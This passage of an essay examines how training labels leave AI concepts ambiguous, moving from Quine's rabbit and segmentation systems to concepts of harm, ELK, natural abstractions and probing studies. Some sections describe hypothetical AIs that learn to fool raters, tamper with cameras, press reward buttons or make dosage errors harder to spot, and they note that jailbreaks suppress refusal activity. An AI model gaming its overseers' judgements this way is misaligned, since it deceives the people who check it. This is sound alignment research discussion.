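Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, tested parts more directly by gradually changing an object and asking whether its name still applied. They used an image generator to make pictures of 90 things and gave each an invented name. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich", 30 combined familiar things, such as a boar and a toaster, and 30 resembled nothing that exists. The researchers then altered each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 cumulative steps. Some changes affected only the colour, texture or background, while others distorted the object's shape or added or removed parts. The full collection has 19,176 images.

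In the main comparison, a model received the original picture with its new name, followed by an altered version. It rated from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed that both could have the same name. Thirty people did the same for 800 pairs of pictures, and each pair received three human ratings.

The five models were Qwen-2 VL 7B, Idefics-3 8B, Molmo-2 8B, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All are small or fast models from earlier generations, far behind the leading models of late 2026. The results show how some widely used kinds of vision-language model behave, but may not hold for the best current ones.

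The models' ratings largely agreed with people's about which changes mattered most. The rank correlation between their average ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics-3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o Mini. Adding or removing parts lowered both sets of ratings fastest, followed by changes of shape. Changes of colour usually made little difference to either.

However, the models gave much higher ratings for keeping the name. By the tenth step of removing parts or changing the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most of the models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. By the last step, people also rated altered unfamiliar objects about two points lower than altered familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same.

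Tür and colleagues connect this difference with the theory that people believe familiar kinds have a hidden nature that survives changes to their appearance. A simpler possibility is that people have seen many damaged chairs and know what a chair can lose and still be a chair, but they had seen only one example of each new object.

The models may have given higher ratings than people partly because they tend to agree. Tür and colleagues tested this on only one model, Qwen-2, by showing it pairs of pictures of completely different objects and asking whether both could have the same name. Its most common answer was 3, but in 30 per cent of cases it answered 6, which meant "agree". They also inspected 100 of the altered pictures and found 18 faulty, for example because the generator had removed one part and added another. These faults add noise to the ratings, but they can't easily explain why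 the models' ratings were higher, since models and people were shown the same pictures.

The ratings count against some interpretations of the new words. If "dax" had meant a colour or a texture to the models, removing a leg should have made little difference to the ratings, and if it had meant one particular knob, only removing that knob should have made much difference.

The ratings don't count against the reading "undetached dax part". After a dax loses two legs, what remains has undetached dax parts if and only if it is still a dax, so the readings "dax" and "undetached dax part" predict the same rating however many legs are lost.

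But the experiment found a difference between the models and the people, because it included altered objects that one group accepted and the other rejected.

### Systems that outline whole and part

Segmentation systems, which draw an outline, or mask, around something in an image, routinely have to choose between a whole and one of its parts. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Meta that draws a mask when a user clicks on a picture. A click on a shirt could be a request for the shirt or for the person wearing it, and the click alone doesn't show which.

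An earlier version of the system gave one outline per click, and it tended to average the possible answers. If half the training clicks on shirts come with an outline of the shirt and half with an outline of the person, the best single prediction for a point on the person's trousers is a probability of 0.5 that it belongs inside the outline. The resulting outline is blurred and matches neither the shirt nor the person.

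Mintun and colleagues therefore had the system give three outlines for each click. They found this was usually enough to cover a whole, a part and a part of that part. During training, only the best of the three counts towards the penalty:

$$L = \min(L_1, L_2, L_3)$$

Here $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ measure how far each outline is from the one in the training data. One output can therefore specialise in shirts and another in people, and neither is penalised when the other is right. The system also estimates how good each outline is, so it can choose one if the user doesn't.

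The system's results depended heavily on which of its three outlines was counted. Mintun and colleagues compared it with an earlier system on 23 datasets, each of which gave only one correct outline per click. It did better on 16 datasets when they used the outline it was most confident about, and on all 23 when they used whichever outline was closest to the correct one. In the seven datasets where it did better only by the second method, it had often drawn a good outline but ranked a different one above it.

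Extra clicks also help show what the user wants outlined. When the target was a person, the system's outline overlapped with the correct one by about 55 per cent on average after one click and about 90 per cent after three. A user who clicks on both the shirt and the trousers is unlikely to want only the shirt. Extra clicks can only distinguish between interpretations that cover different areas of the image, so they wouldn't distinguish a person from all of the person's undetached parts.

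Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe a later version, *SAM 3*, that takes words instead of clicks. Given a short phrase, such as "striped cat", it outlines everything in the image that fits. They call this task "intrinsically ambiguous". "Mouse" could mean the animal or the computer device, and people disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame.

Before Carion and colleagues changed the system to handle ambiguity, it tended to give several conflicting answers at once. If half the training examples of "mirror" include the frame and half don't, the system does best by giving both answers with 50 per cent confidence. They added a component that produces two alternative sets of answers, trained in the same way as the three outlines, and a classifier that predicts which set is more likely to be right. This reduced the number of overlapping outlines by 15 per cent.

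SAM 3 has a component that chooses among the ways annotators usually understood a phrase. For part of the test, Carion and colleagues collected outlines from three people for each phrase and scored SAM 3 against whichever was closest to its own. SAM 3 scored 54 out of 100, and people scored about 73.

Users can also correct the system by drawing boxes around examples, but the boxes have to match the phrase. Someone who types "fish" can't then box only the tails, because the system has no defined way to combine the two. To ask for tails, they have to change the phrase.

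These systems can distinguish a fish from its tail far more reliably than a four-picture test could show. But they learned this from outlines, which contain information that captions don't. Carion and colleagues' best training data had 52 million outlines for four million phrases, and people or other models had checked the outlines. The systems' success is therefore weak evidence of what a model could learn from words and whole scenes alone.

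SAM 3 also gives one outline for each thing that fits the phrase, so fifty overlapping outlines of one rabbit would be wrong. This is consistent with "rabbit" applying to whole rabbits, but also with the part manual, on which "one rabbit" means "rabbit parts, all of one animal".

### Following a thing through video

In video, an ambiguous click can have consequences much later. Carion and colleagues give the example of a user who clicks on a bicycle tyre when only the tyre is in view. When the rest of the bicycle appears, the system must either keep following the tyre or expand the outline to the whole bicycle. SAM 2, the version before SAM 3, handled this by predicting several outlines in each frame. If the user didn't click again, it carried forward the one with the highest confidence score.

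SAM 3 follows everything in a video that fits a phrase. In each frame, a detector outlines the things that match the phrase, and a tracker predicts the outlines of the things it was already following. If a detected outline and a predicted one overlap enough, the system treats them as the same thing and keeps its identity label. If the detector finds something the tracker wasn't following, the system gives it a new label.

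Mistakes are common when objects overlap or pass behind one another, so SAM 3 waits about half a second before showing its answer. It drops a new label unless the detector confirms it in at least half of the frames during that time. It also stores how each object looked in earlier frames and estimates whether the object is hidden. On one difficult set of videos, SAM 3 scored 60.3, compared with 47.9 for the last version of SAM 2. When it had to find objects from a phrase and then follow them, it reached more than 80 per cent of the human score.

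A video test can catch errors that a test with photographs can't. If a rabbit goes behind a log and comes out again, giving it a new label would lower a system's score, and so would giving its old label to a different rabbit.

But we can't tell from the score whether the label stands for one lasting rabbit or for a series of rabbit stages that belong together, because both readings give the same correct label in every frame, including those after the log.

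SAM 3's tracker works by carrying information about an object from one frame to the next. If a state's function helps determine what it represents, this is a reason to say that the tracker represents objects that persist over time. But the detector is the component that responds to the word "rabbit", and it examines each frame without needing information about which rabbit is which. Carion and colleagues trained the tracker after the detector and left their shared image encoder unchanged. The system can therefore follow a rabbit on request, even though the component that connects the word with the image did not have to learn that rabbits persist over time.

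## Why the same problem arises for concepts of human values

People who use SAM 3 can see when its outline includes the wrong thing, but developers who want a model to avoid harm have no outline to check. They typically collect examples of what a model might write, ask people to label the harmful ones, and train the model to reproduce the labels. Like captions, the labels fit more than one interpretation. "Harmful" could refer to what actually harms someone, what raters judge harmful, or what people write about disapprovingly.

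The three readings agree about instructions for poisoning a neighbour, and probably about most examples a developer would think to include. But cases where they disagree aren't hard to find.

| Case | Harms someone | Raters judge it harmful | People write disapprovingly about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for poisoning a neighbour | yes | yes | yes |
| Medical advice with a dosage error that nobody notices | yes | no | no |
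| A safe chemistry recipe that looks like one for a bomb | no | yes | no |
| A film with a disappointing ending | no | no | yes |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so a developer could in principle rule out the wrong readings by adding examples like the last three. The dosage error is the difficult case, because the raters who would have to label it correctly didn't notice it.

Value words also have rival candidate referents that no example could separate. Suikkanen (2017), in *Non-Naturalism and Reference*, points out that one could in principle describe every possible good thing in purely natural terms, then join the descriptions with "or". If two things can't differ in goodness without also differing in some natural way, the property of fitting one of these descriptions belongs to all good things and nothing else. One could make a similar list for harm. A model that avoided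 everything on that list would avoid exactly the harmful actions, so it makes no practical difference whether its concept refers to harm or to the property of being on the list.

Rival interpretations of a concept like harm matter more for safety when they recommend different actions in new situations. For example, a model that avoids harm will correct a wrong dose, but a model that avoids what raters judge harmful has a reason to correct it only if a rater might notice, and making the error harder to spot would work just as well.

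An inseparable rival could still cause problems if a model combined it with ordinary meanings for the other words. Suppose someone asks a model to help as many people as possible, and it takes "people" to mean person-stages but counts them one by one. It might then prefer giving one person 80 more years of life to giving two people 30 more years each. Quine's stage manual avoids this because it also changes how one counts.

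### Pointing at a strawberry

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, describes an AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. To teach it what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal. A second person watches and presses a button on seeing a strawberry. Each label therefore comes at the end of a chain of causes:

strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → second person sees it → second person decides it is a strawberry → button press

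The developers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the labels also fit later links in the causal chain. If the AI learned to produce whatever makes the second person think there is a strawberry, a realistic plastic one would be enough. If it learned to produce button presses, it could build a small robot to press the button. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* adds a simpler failure, in which the AI learns a pattern of pixels and holds a picture of a strawberry up to the webcam.

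All these readings would fit perfect labels equally well. But real raters make mistakes, and Yudkowsky argues that this favours the later links. Suppose the second person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when a scarf is on the pedestal. A concept of strawberries can't account for that label, because the mistake happens later in the chain. A concept of what presses the button can include banana peels as well as everything about strawberries that affects the button.

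Invented figures for "harmful" show how strong this pressure could be. Suppose raters label 10,000 answers and get 300 wrong, all of them among the 1,000 longest and most technical. One model predicts the labels from harm alone and allows for a 3 per cent chance of error everywhere. Another also knows that raters are wrong about 30 per cent of the technical answers and none of the rest. If the penalty is again −log of the probability given to the correct label, the two models' average penalties are

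$$-(0.97\ln 0.97 + 0.03\ln 0.03) \approx 0.135$$

$$-0.1\,(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.061$$

Over all the labels, the data are about 10³²⁰ times more probable under the second model than under the first. Hardly any prior preference for the first model could outweigh that.

Letting the AI experiment doesn't help. If it makes a plastic strawberry to find out whether this counts, the second person is fooled and presses the button, so the answer appears to be yes. Adding a third person who can overrule the second doesn't solve the problem, because the AI could fool the third person too. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI could describe the plastic strawberry and ask about it before making one. It could also stay very close to the labelled examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket.

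The model that best predicts the labels may well contain a concept of harm. The second model in the example could first estimate whether an answer is harmful and then whether the rater will notice. Yudkowsky considers training methods that would keep everything about the rater in a separate part of the model, so that developers could build the goal from the other part. The risk is that the concept of a strawberry becomes complicated enough to contain a hidden model of the rater. Yudkowsky also warns that the problem may appear only once an AI understands people well enough to predict their mistakes, so a method could work on weaker systems and then fail on stronger ones.

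### Two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study a similar choice between two readings. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would leave the diamond safe. Others would let a thief take it, but the camera would still show a diamond because it had been tampered with. To predict that image, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering.

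The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, and states whether the diamond is there.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and states that.

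In the training cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same penalty. They differ when the thief has fooled the camera, which is when the developers most need an honest answer. The same could happen with medical advice. If asked whether a dose is safe, one reporter would draw on all the model's information about the drug, while the other would predict what a doctor reading the advice would think.

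If people make even one mistake in labelling, the human simulator can copy it and get a lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's argument here but are more hopeful about this part of the problem. Developers could penalise only answers that people are confident are wrong, or train another AI to point out how a person might be mistaken. They could also recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. If a method needed only 10,000 examples to learn the direct translator, it could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

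They consider the tie itself the more fundamental difficulty, because the outcome then depends on the prior, which here is the kind of solution the training process tends to find. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state, since a human simulator ignores whatever the camera misses. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state only to pick at random among the situations that would fit the video, so its answers vary without carrying any more information about the diamond.

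Even a direct translator wouldn't by itself supply a concept of harm. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and treat "How good are the consequences?" as far outside its scope. They hope people can make such evaluations themselves if they get honest answers to factual questions. Those answers would deal with the dosage error, but people who know all the facts may still be wrong about what is harmful.

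Christiano and colleagues' work also touches on Quine's question about sameness. They imagine an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. Someone asks it whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. It should say yes if nothing has happened to the chair, but not if someone has swapped it for an exact copy. They want the AI to distinguish these two explanations of why the chair looks the same, which an AI could do whether "chair" refers to a lasting object or to stages that belong together.

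They treat a strawberry that an AI has assembled from atoms in much the same way. It may be unclear whether this counts as a strawberry, but it clearly didn't grow on a plant. People who care about the difference can ask where the object came from, then where the plant came from, and so on back to plants that existed before the AI did anything unusual. As in the causal theory of reference, an object's history helps determine whether a concept applies to it when its present features can't settle the question.

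### Judgements that people can get wrong

Leo Gao (2023), in *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, applies the argument to models that learn from text or images in general. People have some procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough fake can make it give the wrong answer. Learning this procedure, including its mistakes about fakes, helps a model predict what people will write or do. Learning what is "actually" a tree helps much less, because people react to what looks like a tree to them.

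Gao suggests that something might "actually" be a tree if people would call it one after improving their judgement as far as possible in ways they endorse, such as studying biology. But this process might never settle on an answer, or might settle on a strange one. Asking the model in plain English for "real trees" doesn't solve the problem either, since the model still has to interpret "real". When a reader suggested that live human feedback would teach a model the right concept, Gao replied that someone could replace the tree with a papier-mâché one and get the same feedback.

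Gao once hoped that a model trained on human text would understand human values well enough for developers to use that understanding as the model's goal. Gao now expects that the model would learn the judgements people actually make, and that an AI trying hard to satisfy those judgements would look for ways to fool the people making them. This worry is about very capable systems, and Gao agrees that the imperfect concept could plausibly be good enough for a model that doesn't try as hard to satisfy it, such as one that helps people build a safer successor.

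John Wentworth, who developed the theory of natural latents with Lorell, has a different view of what the labels refer to. An isolated group of people living among trees would surely develop a word for them, because trees share so many features that examining a few tells you a lot about the rest. For Wentworth, "tree" refers to this pattern in the world. People's procedures for spotting trees are attempts to track the pattern, and a papier-mâché tree passes these procedures without fitting it.

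The pattern can be definite even if it's unclear whether some cases belong to it. A statistician can give the exact average and spread of a cluster of points while being unsure whether a point at the edge belongs to the cluster. Similarly, the word "tree" can refer to something even if nobody has decided whether a log or an acorn is a tree. People also change their minds about what they value as they learn more, and Wentworth takes "human values" to refer to the pattern these changes are moving towards.

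This fits the way people talk about harm. Many people once thought that smoking was harmless, and we now say that they were wrong, not that smoking became harmful when opinion changed. If "harmful" meant "judged harmful", nobody could have discovered that smoking had been harming people before they judged it harmful. The texts that models learn from describe many such discoveries, so a model needs to distinguish "harmful" from "thought to be harmful" to understand them well. Gao could accept all this and still be unsure which of the two a model would follow when training rewards it for pleasing raters.

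A sceptic can also question whether each word reflects just one pattern. A person might call a log a tree in one conversation and not in another because "tree" has two related meanings, so a learner needs a rule for deciding when to treat two uses as attempts to apply the same concept. This choice matters for "harmful", which some people use for offensive jokes and others only for injury or loss. One learner could find a single broad pattern in these uses where another finds two.

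### Are human values a natural category?

Wentworth's view of reference helps with AI only if a very different mind would find the same pattern. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the general claim that many kinds of learner in the same world will arrive at roughly the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth puts the probability at about 10 to 20 per cent that powerful AI will think in concepts with no workable translation into ours, which he takes to be Yudkowsky's view. In the most extreme case, even an obedient AI would fail to follow an instruction to avoid harm, because nothing in its thinking would correspond to harm. An AI that wanted to keep people around would keep whatever fitted its own category of people, which might exclude us.

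Yudkowsky makes a less sweeping claim in a comment under the essay. He expects AI to share some of our concepts for predicting the natural world, such as "electron", and fewer of our concepts about what one can do with things. He expects the largest differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one example, since a mind that never makes an effort might have no such category. "Apple" isn't reflective. Yudkowsky thinks human values are "heavily reflective".

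Harm seems to be partly reflective. A visitor from another planet could identify a broken leg as a change in a body. It is less clear that the visitor could tell from bodies alone whether a kind lie harms the person who believes it, because that seems to depend on what people care about.

But for an AI, human minds are part of the outside world. One reply in the same discussion is that a person could learn what an alien species values without sharing those values. Another is that an AI that has to predict people will represent their goals, because predicting someone's movements from "she wants to get home" takes less computation than predicting them from a description of her brain. The second reply also gives a reason to doubt Gao's claim that idealised concepts are of little use for prediction. Someone who knows the correct answer to a maths problem can better predict the mistakes students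 will make. Similarly, an AI might better predict people's confused statements about harm if it had worked out what they were trying to express.

The comparison with maths assumes that everyone is trying to reach the same answer. People from different cultures may never agree about harm, however long they think about it, and people often act against the values they state. Another participant argues that what we think we want and what we would endorse if we were more enlightened are both too incoherent to apply in very unfamiliar circumstances. Wentworth has been more confident that the things people care about are natural categories than that "human values" is one. Any capable learner might easily find the concepts of pain, injury and freedom, even if there is no natural way to weigh them against one another.

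Evidence that today's models develop similar concepts doesn't settle the dispute. These models learn mostly from photographs that people took and texts that people wrote, so their shared training data could explain the similarity. A model trained mainly on other kinds of measurement would better test whether the world itself leads learners to the same concepts. For the practical question, though, it may be enough that models trained on human data learn human concepts.

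Having a concept of harm also differs from acting on it. An AI could represent human values accurately, because this helps it predict people, and still have quite different goals. Yudkowsky suspects that his disagreement with Wentworth is more about whether training can reliably direct an AI towards a chosen goal. Wentworth replied that they probably agree about this, as he doesn't expect ordinary machine learning to do so either. He has no single alternative in mind, but gives the example of finding the concept inside a model and redirecting the model towards it.

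### Moral Twin Earth

Philosophers ask what fixes the reference of "good" or "wrong" for people. On Richard Boyd's theory, "good" refers to the natural property that governs people's main uses of the word in a way that improves their beliefs. The best-known objection comes from Horgan and Timmons, who defend it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In their thought experiment, the amount of suffering an act causes governs how people on Earth use "wrong". On Moral Twin Earth, whether an act breaks certain rules, such as a rule against lying, governs how people use the word. People on both planets use it to criticise one another and to decide what to do.

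A visitor from Earth says that a kind lie isn't wrong, and an inhabitant of Twin Earth says that it is. Most people feel that the two speakers disagree about a single question, whereas in Putnam's story about "water" it was natural to conclude that the two populations were talking about different liquids. But if "wrong" refers to whatever governs each population's use of the word, both speakers are right and they don't disagree.

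The same question arises if two companies train models on labels from the two planets and each model reproduces its own labels perfectly. If whatever governs the labels fixes the reference of "wrong", neither model can misclassify kind lies. But if the visitor and the twin really disagree, one model has learned the wrong concept, and comparing its outputs with its own labels could not reveal the error.

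Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, replies that the objection overlooks a knowledge-related condition that Boyd's theory places on what a word can refer to. Others reply that moral words have privileged referents. If the property of being wrong is more natural than its rivals, both populations' words could refer to it even though the two populations use those words differently, and at least one population would then be making mistakes.

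Suikkanen thinks that supporters of Boyd's theory need something like this anyway. A chain of causes leads people to say "good", as in the strawberry example, and causation alone doesn't determine which link the word refers to. One can also construct endless artificial properties by taking a different link from each occasion. Naturalness rules these out because the things that share such a property needn't resemble one another. Suikkanen claims only that this follows if naturalness helps fix reference, which remains controversial.

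Naturalness helps less against the rival referent that worries AI researchers, the property of being judged harmful by raters. Cases of this property have something in common, since the same kind of event happens in the rater's mind each time, and the property may be easier to define than harm. Suikkanen acknowledges in a note that a similar difficulty arises for goodness, because all the things we consider good also share the sociological property of being conventionally good. A defender of privileged referents would have to show that goodness is more natural than conventional goodness.

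*Normative Reference Magnets* (Williams 2018) derives the stable reference of "wrong" from moral assumptions and a theory of interpretation. Roughly, the theory says that the correct interpretation of people is the one that makes their thoughts and actions most reasonable. If people avoid and blame whatever they call "wrong", the word refers to what it is reasonable to avoid and blame. This would rule out "judged wrong by raters" as what the word refers to, because it isn't reasonable to blame someone just because a rater made a mistake. But anyone who applied this theory to a model would already need to know what is reasonable, which is much of what developers hoped the model would learn from the labels.

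Even a theory of reference might not settle what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a hypothetical visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows everything about what is wrong in our sense and in the twins' sense, but still has to decide which sense to act on. A developer who knew exactly what "harmful" refers to in each group's labels would face the same decision.

### Concepts before values

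In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Their example is a child and an adult dividing juice. A young child thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and the adult might agree that the shares should be equal but disagree about which shares are equal. Lessons in fairness wouldn't help, because the child lacks a concept of volume.

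They also mention a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, and attribute the accident to the system having no concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. A rule against hitting pedestrians is of little use if the system doesn't recognise them.

Rane and colleagues introduce the problem with Quine's rabbit, but in all their examples of failure, including the system that identified wolves by snow, the rival interpretations can be told apart. Their goal is for people to communicate with AI as effectively as they do with one another. Rabbit stages reasonably don't matter for this goal, since two people could differ about them without ever misunderstanding each other. But a model that follows raters' judgements rather than harm itself could also meet the goal, because it would talk about harm just as people do. They note that training on human feedback changes a model's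 behaviour, but that nobody knows whether it gives the model human-like concepts.

The proposed order works well for juice because volume isn't itself a value. It is harder to follow for harm, because deciding whether a kind lie is harmful already involves deciding how much honesty matters. A developer can first check that a model understands injury, consent and deception, but may then have to teach the concept of harm and the values together.

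### How far the comparison with children holds

Children usually come to use "rabbit" as adults do, even though the scenes in which they hear the word leave its reference open. Models may not learn "harmful" as reliably. People can reasonably assume that they mean the same thing by a word because they have similar bodies, experiences and ways of using language, but Rane and colleagues are cautious about extending that assumption to an AI.

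Having a body matters more for learning the concept "harmful" than for learning "rabbit". A child who touches a hot pan feels the pain before anyone says "that hurt". The child has evidence of pain that doesn't depend on an adult's judgement, and so can tell that an adult who says "that didn't hurt" is wrong. A model trained on labels has no such evidence. It can read many accounts by people who discovered that something had harmed them, but it still depends on somebody having noticed the harm.

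Shared priors also help children learn words. In the word-learning experiments, children tended to favour whole objects, as adults do, so their first guess was often right even though the scenes couldn't confirm it. Nobody knows whether a model's first guess about "harmful" would be the one its developers intend. The Alignment Research Center considers cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator. Training biased towards simple, fast solutions would then favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reading.

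Adults also correct children, though a model may receive far more corrections than any child. A correction shows only that someone objected. A child whose parents scold it whenever they catch it misbehaving could conclude that "naughty" means "likely to make my parents angry", and learn to hide what it does. Children have other evidence, such as a crying sibling and their own memory of being hit. Their parents also usually understand the situation better than they do and can often find out what happened. But when a model knows more about medicine than its raters, they may not notice its dosage errors.

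## Evidence on what models' value concepts track

A study can distinguish between rival readings of a value word only if it includes cases where the readings give different results. One simple way to make such cases is to change a few words in a familiar moral scenario, so that it looks much the same but means something quite different.

### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rated moral scenarios much as people did. Schröder and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), using 30 scenarios and a reworded version of each. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both versions. They told both the people and the models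 that some of the behavior might seem bizarre and that surprising words weren't errors.

The table gives average ratings for six of the scenarios, before and after rewording.

| Original | Reworded | People | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | Looking for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
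| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win | Running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | Rescuing a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Leaving children in a hot car for two hours | For two seconds | −3.35 → −1.87 | −3.90 → −3.65 |

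Across all 30 scenarios, people's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, ignoring the direction of the change. GPT-4o mini's ratings moved by 0.42 points, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. Ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama further trained to answer psychological questions as people do, moved by 1.25. All four models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original scenarios (0.97 to 0.99), but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the reworded ones.

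Most of GPT-4o mini's ratings in the table are what we would expect if its concept of an unethical act were a concept of text that resembles descriptions of unethical acts. But some changes in meaning did affect its ratings, since it rated killing rats 2.4 points higher than killing stray cats.

People's ratings aren't a perfect standard either. People rated leaving children in a car for two seconds −1.87 on average, so some may have been skimming too. They also disagreed widely about some of the reworded scenarios, and an average near zero could mean that everyone found the act neutral or that half approved and half objected. Unlike the people, the models were given examples of rated scenarios first, which may have affected how they used the scale.

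Some results are more favourable to the models. Llama and Centaur responded to more of the changes, and their ratings of the reworded scenarios still correlated with people's at 0.64 and 0.61. But Schröder and colleagues found that the rewording affected these two models' ratings differently from people's. All four models are several generations behind the leading ones of late 2026, which probably respond to far more of these changes.

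A high correlation can also hide large differences. If people rate three acts 1, 2 and 3, and a model rates them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though each of the model's ratings is a point too high. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar result from a comparison by Matthew Grizzard. Two OpenAI models predicted how 940 people would rate 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations.

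A model can rate a scenario differently from people without having misunderstood it. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study in which training raw models to be assistants made them worse at imitating people, and more so with each new generation. A newer model might rate leaving children in a car for two seconds at zero. The average person would disagree, but the model would arguably have read the scenario more carefully.

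These studies treat people's ratings as the right answers. They can show whether a model's judgements depend on the meaning of a scenario or its wording, but not whether the model tracks what is wrong or what people judge to be wrong.

### What a probe learns from its labels

A rating is only an output, and researchers who want to know what a model's internal activity tracks often use probes. To build one for harm, they give the model many requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless. For each request they record the activity at one point in the network as a list of numbers, *h*. They then look for weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the following probability high for the harmful requests and low for the others:

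$$P(\text{harmful}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

A simpler method is to subtract the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, *d*, is a direction in the space of possible activity. Researchers can score a new request by how far the activity it produces lies along *d*.

A probe inherits any ambiguity in its labels. Suppose, for example, that the activity consists of just two numbers. The first is 1 if the request is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and the second is 1 if the model is about to refuse and 0 if it isn't. Chatbots usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so nearly all the examples are (1, 1) or (0, 0), and *d* is (1, 1). This probe classifies every ordinary request correctly. But a harmful request that the model accepts, (1, 0), and a harmless request that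 it refuses, (0, 1), both score 1, halfway between the two groups.

Now suppose the researchers add as many of these mixed cases as there are ordinary ones. If they label every request by whether it is harmful, the average activity is (1, 0.5) for harmful requests and (0, 0.5) for harmless ones, so *d* becomes (1, 0) and the probe measures harm alone. If they label the same requests by whether the model refuses, *d* becomes (0, 1) and the probe measures refusal alone, even though the network hasn't changed.

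The same reasoning applies to harms that raters miss. If raters label unnoticed dosage errors "harmless", the probe that best fits those labels will track the raters' judgement, even if another part of the network's activity tracks the danger perfectly.

### Harmful requests and refused requests

Researchers have faced the first ambiguity in practice. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in models' activity that is closely tied to refusing. Adding this direction made models refuse 100 harmless instructions. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so it measured what the models wrote, not how they interpreted the instructions. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues, people often assumed this direction also represented harmfulness.

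Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption on models from the Llama and Qwen families. They first recorded the models' activity in ordinary cases, in which a model refused a harmful instruction or accepted a harmless one. The activity formed two clusters, which Zhao and colleagues point out could reflect harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. They then checked which cluster was closer to the mixed cases, in which a model accepted a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one.

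The answer depended on the position in the prompt. At the last piece of the user's instruction, harmful instructions tended to fall near other harmful instructions, even if the model went on to accept them. But at the last of the standard markers that chat software adds after the instruction, a harmful instruction that the model was about to accept fell nearer to the harmless ones it accepted. The models therefore seem to represent whether an instruction is harmful before they represent whether to refuse it, and the two don't always match.

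The harmless instructions that a model refused presumably included some that look dangerous, such as a safe chemistry recipe that resembles one for a bomb. At the earlier position, the activity these instructions produced tended to fall near that of other harmless instructions, which is some evidence that the activity doesn't just track alarming words.

Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the activity linked to refusal but left much of the activity linked to harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness activity to build a detector. On one model, it recognised 75 per cent of the harmful prompts that used persuasion techniques, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness activity also persisted after further training that taught models to accept harmful instructions.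 *HARC* (2026) likewise describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, and trains models to link the two so that jailbreaks work less well.

### Changing the activity

A probe can find information that a network never uses, as with the grass in photographs of rabbits. Researchers can test whether a direction affects what a model does by steering, which means adding a multiple of that direction to the model's activity and seeing whether the output changes.

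Zhao and colleagues found that steering along either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions had different functions. They therefore followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Judging the instruction harmful then called for "Certainly", while an ordinary refusal called for "No".

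Steering a harmless instruction along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

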